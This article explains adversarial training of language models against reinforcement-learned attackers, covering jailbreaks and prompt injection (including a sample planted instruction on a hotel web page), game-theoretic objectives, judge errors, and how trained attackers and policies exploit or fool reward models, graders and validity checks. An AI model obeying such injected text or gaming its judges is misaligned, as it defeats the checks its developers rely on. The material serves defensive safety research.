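# Training a neural network against a population of reinforcement-learned attackers

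## What the method is and the ideas it rests on

Adversarial training with learned attackers is a way to make a neural network more reliable on inputs designed to make it fail. Developers train other networks to write such inputs, and they train the network they want to protect on what those attackers produce. Papers call the protected network the target, the defender, the victim, the blue team or, most plainly, the base network. A population is a set of attackers from which training draws opponents. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, but the idea is older. It comes from game theory and from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to withstand the worst disturbance the designer allows for.

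### One round of training

The attacker receives a goal, such as making a customer-service model promise a refund that company policy forbids, and writes a message. The base network replies. A judge, which may be a short program, a classifier or another language model, checks whether the reply broke a stated criterion of the task, which counts as a violation. After a violation, the attacker gets a reward of, say, +1 and the base network gets −1; otherwise the rewards are reversed. A learning algorithm then adjusts each network's weights to make the behavior that earned reward more likely, so both networks are slightly different in the next round.

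*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a small experiment in which each round starts with the attacker writing 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, 1,536 in all. The base network answers them, a classifier marks the successes, and the attacker trains for one pass. The updated attacker then writes a new batch and trains again. After that, the base network trains on the successful attacks, provided there are at least four. Its training data also contains harmless requests, with its original answer marked as better than a refusal. Without them, the network could defeat every attack by refusing all requests.

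The loop can also use criteria that don't concern harm. A patent application, *Performance of a Neural Network Using Automatically Uncovered Failure Cases* (2023), describes the testing half of the method for translation and text-to-speech systems as well as chatbots.

### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red teaming means probing a model for bad outputs, by hand or by machine, usually to fix the problems found. For example, a person might red team a recipe assistant by trying to get it to suggest peanuts to a user who has declared a peanut allergy.

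A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to output content its developer trained it not to produce, often by rewording a request or presenting it as fiction. For example, if an AI homework tutor refuses to give out answers, a pupil might ask it for a short play in which a teacher reads them aloud.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it follow instructions that its developer or user did not give. For example, a travel assistant opens a hotel's web page to compare prices, and a line on the page tells any AI system reading it to finish with a limerick. The injection works if the assistant includes the limerick. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection because the text arrives through a web page, document or tool. In direct prompt injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. To handle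 the indirect injection in this example correctly, the base network has to ignore the planted line and still compare the prices.

### Reinforcement learning, as far as the method needs it

Reinforcement learning needs only a score, not the examples of correct output that supervised training requires. This suits attackers well, since nobody has to know in advance what a successful attack looks like.

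The attacker and the base network are both policies, which are functions that take a situation and return a probability for each possible action. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward is a number that measures how well things went. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language-model training usually gives one reward for the whole reply and treats all its tokens as a single action. The attacker's action serves as the base network's situation.

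A policy gradient is an estimate of how to change the weights so that expected reward rises. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common form:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient points in the direction that makes that action more likely, and the advantage $\hat A_t$ sets the size and sign of the update. The advantage is how much better the action did than the policy's average from the same situation. A success against a base network that resists almost every attack should therefore count for more than a success against one that is easy to attack. Subtracting an average also makes the gradient estimate less noisy without biasing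 it.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues built on this. It takes several training steps on one batch of samples, which is economical but risky, because the policy can run far from the one that produced the samples. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's new and old probability and maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

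With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability from 0.10 improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12, where clipping takes effect. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint.

PPO normally estimates the average with a second network, the critic, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as typically the same size as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic. The policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If an attacker writes 16 attacks towards one goal and four succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the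 mean is 0.25. After dividing by the standard deviation, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal, so neither side learns much when one side always wins.

One more piece keeps the policy from wandering. The KL penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one training started from:

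$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives the usual reason for this penalty: a policy that drifts too far can exploit weaknesses in the reward model and score higher without improving. Either player can do the same here. A base network can drift into stilted evasions that score well with the judge, and an attacker can drift into repeating one trick. Lambert notes, however, that many developers training models to reason now switch the penalty off.

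### The game the two sides play

Let $r(x,y)$ be the judge's score for reply $y$ to input $x$, high when the base network keeps to its criteria. With $n$ attackers, and a rule $p$ for drawing one of them each time, the general objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{i\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \pi_{\phi_i}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

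The objective is the base network's average score over many draws. In each draw, a randomly chosen attacker $i$ writes an input and the base network answers it. Training adjusts the base network's weights $\theta$ to raise the average and each attacker's own weights $\phi_i$ to lower it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) sets out an objective of this form for simulated robots, with every attacker drawn equally often. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the single-attacker version for language models.

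This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. As a toy example, suppose an attacker can disguise the same request in two ways, A and B, and the base network can watch for only one at a time. The network scores 1 if it watches for the disguise the attacker uses and 0 otherwise, and the attacker's score is the negative of the network's. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. If the network always watches for A, the attacker's best response is to always use B. The network's best response is then to watch for B, so the attacker goes back to A, and so on forever.

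The cycle stops only if each side chooses between A and B at random with equal probability. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium by adding up what each side could gain by switching to its best response. When the base network watches for A and the attacker uses B, the base network could gain 1 by switching and the attacker could gain nothing, so exploitability is 1. When both sides choose at random with equal probability, exploitability is 0.

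A single fixed attacker and a single fixed base network may have no equilibrium, which is why Vinitsky and colleagues argue for using many attackers. Even at an equilibrium, the base network can still perform poorly. In the toy game, it fails half the time.

The idea works for language models because they can refuse. Liu and colleagues prove that if a plain refusal always scores zero, unsafe replies score below zero and good ones score above it, then a base network at equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. The base network could always refuse and score zero, so its equilibrium score cannot be lower than that. If some prompt made it score below zero, the attacker would gain by sending that prompt every time, so the pair would not have been at equilibrium.

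The theorem is correct, but its guarantee is weaker than it seems. "Safe" means safe according to the judge. For a network that samples its replies at random, the reasoning bounds only the average score on each prompt, and an occasional reply can still be a violation when that average is above zero. Training also may not reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching an exact one is challenging in practice.

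Working systems also depart from the zero-sum game. Wallace and colleagues reward the attacker for a valid failure and the base network for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. If the base network resists an injection but then fails its original task, the attacker gets no reward, so the two rewards don't sum to zero. Game theory explains why both sides should keep learning and provides a target to aim for, but it is a poor basis for a safety guarantee about any particular trained model.

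### From human testers to production models

Red teaming of language models began as manual work. The standard cautionary tale is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within 16 hours, after users got it to post racist and sexually charged tweets.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest early account of careful red teaming by people. In the study, 324 American crowdworkers held conversations with models of 2.7 to 52 billion parameters and tried to make them behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the researchers used these choices to train a model that scores harmlessness. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned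 model of people's preferences supplies the reward, became harder to attack as they grew, but the other kinds of model showed no such trend.

The study is just as useful for what went wrong. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, and some workers filled in a template over and over because that paid better than thinking up new attacks. The models had trained partly on computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks on their ability to write it. The company's own staff, testing informally, found role-play attacks that were missing from the dataset. People also disagreed about what counted as a success, a problem that any automatic judge inherits. When reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 for a yes or no, measured by a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement.

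Earlier in 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues had already automated red teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, training a single attacker by reinforcement learning against a fixed chatbot. They also suggested training both sides together, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. Joint training of language models followed from 2023, when Ma and colleagues introduced GRTS, a method that treats red teaming as a game and adds new attackers as best responses to the current mix.

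The idea of training against a population of opponents came from robot control and game-playing. Vinitsky and colleagues used it on simulated robots in 2020 in a method called RAP, and ARLAS applied it to prompt injection in 2025. *CoER* (2026) trains the attacker and the defender against both past and current versions of each other. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker it trained against a population of base networks and used in training its production model GPT-5.6.

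Full joint training is still not the norm. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that pairing automated red teaming with adversarial training is common in industry and research, but it describes a sequential process of attacking the original model, collecting the successful attacks, and then training on them. One reason is the compute that joint training requires. *SecPO* (2026) calls training an attacker alongside the base network "almost infeasible outside frontier industry labs". That looks too strong, since Liu and colleagues, a university group, did it with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters by having one model play both attacker and defender. However, their game was about harmful requests, and long agent tasks with tools take more compute.

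### What sets it apart from gradient attacks and prompt search

Adversarial training first became popular for image classifiers. An attacker with access to the classifier's weights calculates how the error changes with each pixel, then changes all the pixels slightly to increase the error. This works because pixel values are continuous. Text is made of separate tokens, and a word like "refund" can't be changed by a small amount in the same way, so the calculation gives only a rough guide to which token to try next. Liu and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train language models on freshly optimised attacks sometimes needed hours per attack.

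Reinforcement learning also uses gradients, but they run only through the attacker's own weights. Training the attacker requires just the base network's replies and the judge's score, so the base network can be a black box and the judge can be any program. The two approaches also produce different inputs. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes altering an existing input from generating a new one. Perez and colleagues add that altered inputs in earlier work often looked arbitrary or unintelligible, whereas an attacker initialized from a language model writes sentences a real user might send.

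Evolutionary prompt search also works without the base network's weights. It keeps a pool of prompts, makes variants by rewriting or combining them, tries each on the base network and keeps the best. It is easy to set up because no attacker needs training, but it improves only the prompts, not whatever writes the variants. A trained attacker stores what it has learned in its weights and can apply it to a goal it has never seen. However, it requires a second training run, which can go wrong in its own ways. The two approaches can also be combined. GPT-Red tries drafts on the base network and revises them before submitting one, so each attack includes a small search, and reinforcement learning improves how the attacker searches.

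## How a violation is detected and scored

All rewards in this method come from the judge, so both networks learn to do well on whatever it measures. Developers start with a written criterion, such as "never reveal the customer's PIN". The judge reads the base network's reply, usually with the input that prompted it, and returns a score, which can be a yes or no, a probability, or a grade on a scale.

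The judge can flag a clean reply as a violation or miss a real violation. The attacker gains from false flags and the base network gains from misses, so training pushes towards both kinds of error.

### Exact program checks

The simplest judge is a short program. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a set of training tasks from OpenAI that Python programs can grade. The tasks concern the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a system message outranks the developer's message, which outranks the user's, which outranks text returned by a tool. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the replies that satisfy the $i$-th role's instructions, counting from the most trusted role. Guo and colleagues narrow the acceptable set one role at a time:

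$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this is not empty}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a user asks for a PIN that the developer has told the model to hide, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the user's instruction no longer applies.

Each task has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for the attacker's message and a program that checks the reply. The slot is always in a lower-priority message, so nothing the attacker writes can change the criterion for a correct reply. A language model drafts the task, the program and a few test replies, each meant to pass or fail. The researchers run the program on those replies, drop the tasks where it gives the wrong result, and review the rest by hand. Guo and colleagues say that the tests remove almost all mismatches between criterion and program but don't guarantee a correct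 program.

A program that checks for violations takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, and persuasive text doesn't affect its verdict. However, it checks only what its author thought to check. For example, a program that searches a reply for the digits of a PIN will miss a PIN spelled out in words. ARLAS, the prompt-injection method from 2025, detects leaks with a similar string match.

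Many criteria can't be written as a program. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their dataset because Python code can't grade them objectively. Training on the dataset's simple tasks still helped with harder ones. When GPT-5-Mini was given a written safety policy, the training reduced its unsafe behavior from 6.6% to 0.7%.

### Trained classifiers

A criterion like "don't help anyone cause harm" needs a judge that can interpret text. One option is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to return the probability of a violation. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studies a commercial classifier called Jev and uses one minus the probability of harm as the base network's reward. If Jev puts that probability at 0.2, the reward is 0.8. This method takes little compute, and it gives a slightly risky reply a higher reward than a very risky one.

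The classifier's weakness is that it passes some violations with high confidence. Of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 as safe with at least 93% confidence. It never flagged a safe reply as harmful with equal confidence. Other classifiers tended to miss the same replies. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30, when about three would be expected if the two classifiers' errors were independent.

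Lee and colleagues then trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a fixed set of prompts, without a learned attacker. With the probability reward, the harm that Jev confidently passed decreased in all 11 runs, but in most of them it decreased more slowly than the harm Jev caught, so it made up a growing share of the remaining harm. With a yes-or-no reward from the same judge, confidently passed harm increased in both runs. This is probably because a yes-or-no reward is the same for a reply with a harm probability of 0.4 as for one with 0.01, so it doesn't train the model to lower the probability further.

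The classifier is still useful. With an added reward for helpfulness, training cut the share of test behaviors that drew a harmful reply from the 8-billion-parameter model from 28.7% to at most 3.3% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. But the classifier's remaining misses are hard to remove. Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge doesn't catch the errors it makes confidently, and even frontier language models caught at most one of ten confident misses that human annotators had confirmed.

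### Language models with a rubric

A general language model can also act as the judge if given written grading instructions, and those instructions make a large difference. Early jailbreak studies counted any reply that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success, so useless answers counted too. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a rubric to fix this. The judge gives a refusal zero and rates any other reply on how convincing and specific it is. JADES, a later method, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer to each.

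Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judges on the same human-labelled data, using the same underlying language model for the five that needed one. One dataset has 330 replies, excluding outright refusals, and people had marked 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. JADES agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of the replies and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. The team behind JADES also built one of Mu's two datasets, which could favor their method, but it also came first on the other dataset.

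Rubrics can produce a graded reward too. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues score how close the base network's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer, so GPT-Red can learn from partial progress. Beutel and colleagues, also at OpenAI, generate rule-based rewards for each attack goal.

A language-model judge is vulnerable because its verdict depends on wording and style, which the networks under training control. A more accurate judge seems to reduce the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models against language-model judges that assessed whether answers were correct. Over 12 pairings, the more accurate the judge was at the start, the less the model ended up fooling it, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The uncertainty is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and the result may not carry over to judging safety.

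Using varied judges may also help. In early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an attacker rewarded by a single detector for a single goal produced simpler attacks and exploited the reward more often. The final system used varied language-model judges and showed no significant exploitation. It also gave the attacker more detailed instructions, so the improvement may not be due to the judges alone.

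### Comparisons of two answers

A comparison judge sees two replies to the same input and picks the better one. This is often easier than giving a score, and it is how Ganguli and colleagues collected their harmlessness data. Developers commonly use such choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score $s$. The usual loss for a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)\big)$$

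where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows.

When a scorer is trained on pairwise comparisons, its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so no particular score marks the start of a violation, and developers have to pick a threshold. If both answers are violations, the milder one wins the comparison and training then makes it more likely. The order of the answers can also influence a language-model judge, so Lee and colleagues presented each pair in both orders when they compared models for helpfulness. AdvGame, another method that trains the attacker and base network together, takes its rewards from pairwise comparisons.

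### Why errors matter more as the base network improves

Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean replies. If a share $v$ of all replies are violations, the share of flags that are real, called the judge's precision, is

$$\frac{0.9\,v}{0.9\,v+0.02\,(1-v)}$$

The judge's error rates stay the same in every row below. Only the base network improves.

| True violation rate | Real flags per 10,000 replies | False flags per 10,000 replies | Share of flags that are real |
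|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 140 | 95% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

When fewer than about 2.2% of attacks truly succeed, most of the attacker's rewards come from the judge's false positives. The judge would still count 2% of attacks as successful if the network never failed.

This judge is better than most real ones. Going by its published scores, JADES, the best of Mu's six judges, caught about 92% of the successes in the dataset described above but wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failures. At a true violation rate of 1%, only about 19% of its flags would be correct.

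Reinforcement learning makes the judge's false flags more harmful, because GRPO gives a success more weight the rarer it is in its group. If the base network resists all 16 attacks and the judge wrongly flags one, that attack gets an advantage of about +3.87, more than twice what each success gets when four succeed. At a 2% false-flag rate with independent errors, about 28% of such groups contain at least one false flag. The rate won't stay at 2%, because the attacker is learning to write inputs that cause false flags.

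*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The study included only replies that another judge had flagged, so it left out the easy refusals that judges usually get right. This makes the result too pessimistic for ordinary monitoring, but it is still relevant to training attackers, because they earn reward only from flagged replies.

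The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but it came last once the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. They recommend making this correction and collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

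When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reran a set of human-written prompt injections on GPT-5.6, a production model, the grader recorded one success, and a human check found that the grader was wrong. People can't check every flag this way in a long training run. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) calls imperfect judges a fundamental challenge for this kind of training. It reports tests of its attacker with a different judge from the one that had rewarded it, along with human checks of the scores.

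### Attacks that win without exposing a fault

A judge can apply its criterion correctly and still reward an unrealistic attack. For example, an attacker that could rewrite the base network's tools would win easily, but a real attacker usually can't do that. Developers therefore define a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may see and change, and reject any attack outside it.

GPT-Red may alter a single tool response or a limited set of unprivileged files. For example, it can replace one search result, but it can't edit the file that holds the user's standing instructions to the agent. Wallace and colleagues choose the position of each attack beforehand and sometimes require the attack to match the tool's normal format or stay under a length limit. Programs and language models check these conditions, and an invalid attack gets a reward of zero. If GPT-Red replaces a document with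 an image, the image has to keep the facts the user's task depends on, because the base network could otherwise fail just from missing information.

Jailbreaks need different checks, because an attacker could paste forbidden content into its own message and ask for a translation. The reply would contain forbidden content, but the attacker would have learned nothing new. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks, as well as those that don't look like a plausible user conversation.

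Ambiguous cases are harder to filter out. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the system message bans emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program checks for violations. An attacker got the program to report a violation by asking for a reply in Chinese, though most people wouldn't say that ordinary Chinese text breaks the rule. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used such edge cases. They also collected edge-case attacks from one training run into a benchmark for GPT-5.6. Because some of these attacks exploit ambiguity in the task or the grader, a score on that benchmark partly reflects the grader's quality.

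In another case, the attacker asked for a data structure nested at least 50 levels deep, and the base network was likely to lose track of the brackets and produce invalid output. Invalid output violates the stated criterion, but here it shows a weakness in counting rather than in resisting manipulation. Guo and colleagues try to prevent this by choosing tasks that stay easy whatever the attacker writes.

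The validity checks are also judges, so an attacker can learn to fool them. Wallace and colleagues describe theirs as highly effective, but they base this on a qualitative assessment, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

### ARES: looking for failures that the reward model shares

If the base network produces a violation and the reward model scores it highly, training will reinforce the violation. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for these shared failures and repairs both models.

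In ARES, a language model called the Safety Mentor builds each attack prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. It also writes one harmful answer and one safe answer to the prompt. The reward model scores both answers, which shows whether it can tell them apart. The base network also replies to the prompt, and a separate language-model judge grades that reply from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful). When an attack exposes a failure, ARES raises the sampling weights of that attack's components by up to 40%, subject to a cap. This changes which attacks are sampled but doesn't train the attacker, because the Safety Mentor's own weights stay fixed.

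The repair starts with the reward model, which trains on the cases it scored wrongly, mixed with general data and with examples that discourage needless refusals. The base network then trains by reinforcement learning on the prompts that led it to commit violations, using rewards from the repaired reward model. If the base network trained first, it would learn from the same faulty scores.

Liang and colleagues used a base network of 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model of 4 billion. The share of safe replies on HarmBench rose from 75% to 95%, compared with 88% after the same two-stage repair with a general safety dataset. Wrong refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%. On a difficult set of adversarial prompts, the reward model's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%.

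Repairing the reward model seems to account for much of the gain. When Liang and colleagues retrained only the base network, using 3,000 ARES prompts and the original reward model, it scored 86% on HarmBench. The full procedure, which also repairs the reward model, scored 91% with 2,000 samples.

The separate judge is still a single point of failure, because it helps select the repair data and a judge with the same instructions measures the final safety rates. If the judge can't recognise some kind of harm, the repair may never cover that harm and the results won't show it. Liang and colleagues argue that they avoid circularity because the base network never trains on the judge's scores directly, but they acknowledge that the judge's abilities set an upper limit on the method.

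Three security researchers checked the judge's labels on 100 replies from the search and agreed with all of the "safe" labels and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. That is reassuring for the first search, in which 63.5% of attempts found a failure. In a second search, on the repaired system, the rate was 4.3%, and the remaining failures were often ambiguous. At that rate, a few false flags could make up much of the total.

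### TriPlay-RL: training the judge as a third player

A fixed evaluator becomes less reliable as the attacker finds new kinds of input. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the evaluator too. The attacker, the base network and the evaluator start as copies of the same model and take turns training, for 200, 50 and 50 steps respectively. The evaluator sorts replies into three classes, and the base network gets −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful one.

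The evaluator needs correct labels to learn from, which other models provide. Several safety models vote on whether each reply is safe, and other models then assess its usefulness. The replies come from the ongoing contest, so the evaluator keeps training on the newest attacks.

With 14-billion-parameter models, the attacker's success rate against a separate model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 21.8% to 67.8% of attacks. The base network's attack success rate on JailBreakBench fell from 31.5% to 4.6% of test prompts. The evaluator's results depended heavily on size:

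| Evaluator size | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The largest evaluator was already good before training, and the 8-billion-parameter one was still wrong more than a third of the time after it. The test is probably also easier than real use, because Tan and colleagues kept only the replies on which two automatic labelling methods agreed, which removes most disputed cases. They did not run the same experiment with the evaluator frozen, so the base network's improvement can't be attributed to training the evaluator.

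Using a learned judge mostly shifts the problem of detecting violations to whoever supplies its labels. Taking a majority vote among several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 11% of violations independently, their majority vote misses only about 3.4%. But safety judges tend to make the same mistakes, as Lee and colleagues found with Jev and Llama-Guard-3. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports cases where judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Tan and colleagues themselves warn that errors may grow over repeated rounds.

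The move can still be worthwhile. The judge has to score every reply quickly, but the labellers check only a sample, so they can be slower and more expensive, and some can be people.

Guo and colleagues hypothesise that joint training at large scale may require program-checked rewards, because otherwise both sides could drift away from the real goal. The evidence from GPT-Red is inconclusive. It relies heavily on program checks for direct prompt injection and uses a rubric for jailbreaks, but Wallace and colleagues say that it has had less training on jailbreaks so far.

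## Training one attacker, and why it repeats itself

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning usually finds an attack that works and repeats it. This makes it poor for testing. It is also poor for training, because a base network that learns to handle one kind of attack can stay weak against others. Most research on single attackers aims to make their attacks more varied without making them succeed much less often.

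### The attacker's reward

The attacker reads a goal or a short prompt and writes an attack $x$, and the base network replies with $y$. Training adjusts the attacker's weights $\phi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[B(x)\big]$$

The judge assigns the violation score $v(x,y)$, which is high when the reply breaks a criterion. The expectation averages this score over many attacks and replies, so an attack that works one time in ten adds less than one that works every time. The KL penalty mainly keeps the attacker's text readable, since meaningless strings can also cause violations. The last term is a bonus $B$ for writing something new, weighted by $\lambda$. The earliest attackers were trained without this bonus.

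### Getting the first successes

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the attacker already does occasionally, and at first the attacker rarely succeeds. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues tested an attacker against GPT-4 Turbo before training the attacker with reinforcement learning. About 1% of its jailbreak attempts and 2% of its prompt injections worked. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, measured a success rate of 0.1% against a much smaller chatbot.

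Suppose the judge gives only yes-or-no rewards and GRPO compares attacks in groups of 16. The attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails, which happens 85% of the time at a success rate of 1% and 98% of the time at 0.1%.

A warm start avoids this problem. Developers first train the attacker to imitate attacks that have already worked. Perez and colleagues had a language model write half a million questions, of which 18,444 drew an offensive reply from a chatbot. They trained the attacker on most of these, for a single pass so that it would keep some variety. The share of its questions that drew an offensive reply rose from 3.7% to 8.7%, and they then began reinforcement learning from this trained attacker.

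A graded reward can make the warm start unnecessary. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong and colleagues started from plain GPT-2, a model with only 137 million parameters and no training in attacking. Their reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the reply was to be toxic. An attack that raises that estimate from 1% to 5% gets a higher reward even though the reply is still clean, so training can reinforce it.

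Beutel and colleagues also skipped imitation and put a goal and an example attack in the attacker's prompt instead. They started from a model without safety training, because a safety-trained one may refuse to write attacks.

### Success against variety in 2022

Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was another copy of Gopher, and its task was to open a conversation with a question. A classifier with 1.4 billion parameters estimated the probability $p$ that the reply was offensive, and the reward was

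$$-\log(1-p)$$

with a fixed −3 for any text that contained no question mark. At $p=0.5$ the reward is 0.69 and at $p=0.99$ it is 4.6, so the attacker earned far more for replies the classifier was sure about.

The training loss weighted the KL penalty by $\alpha$ and the reinforcement-learning objective by $1-\alpha$. The researchers trained the attacker with advantage actor-critic, an older policy-gradient method that, like PPO, uses a critic. They froze 64 of the attacker's 80 layers to save memory.

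| Source of the questions | Questions that drew an offensive reply | Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Prompted model shown earlier successes | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Imitation only | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
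| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the strongest penalty, the attacker succeeded about as often as the human adversaries, and its questions were almost as varied. With the weakest penalty, it succeeded three times as often, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The chatbot did answer such questions badly, but a developer who fixed that would have learned little about its other faults.

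This narrowing is called mode collapse, and it occurs in other attackers too. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained against a fixed base network. Of its questions, 54.7% were about stealing and 23.1% about killing. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), when researchers removed the diversity term from an attacker's reward, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were the same garbled string of names.

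### Why maximising reward causes the collapse

Without a novelty bonus, the violation score does not reward variety. An attacker with one attack that always works scores 1, and so does an attacker with a thousand such attacks. If one attack works 90% of the time and another 80%, the highest-scoring strategy is to use the 90% attack every time.

The KL penalty softens this. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the strategy that would be ideal under the violation score and the KL penalty alone:

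$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(\bar v(x)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\bar v(x)$ is the average violation score of attack $x$. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write the 90% attack and the 80% attack. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal attacker writes the 90% attack 2.7 times as often as the other, and with $\beta=0.01$ about 22,000 times as often. A large $\beta$ preserves variety, but it also keeps the attacker close to the starting model, which hardly ever succeeds. Hong and colleagues tried several values and found none that gave both success and variety.

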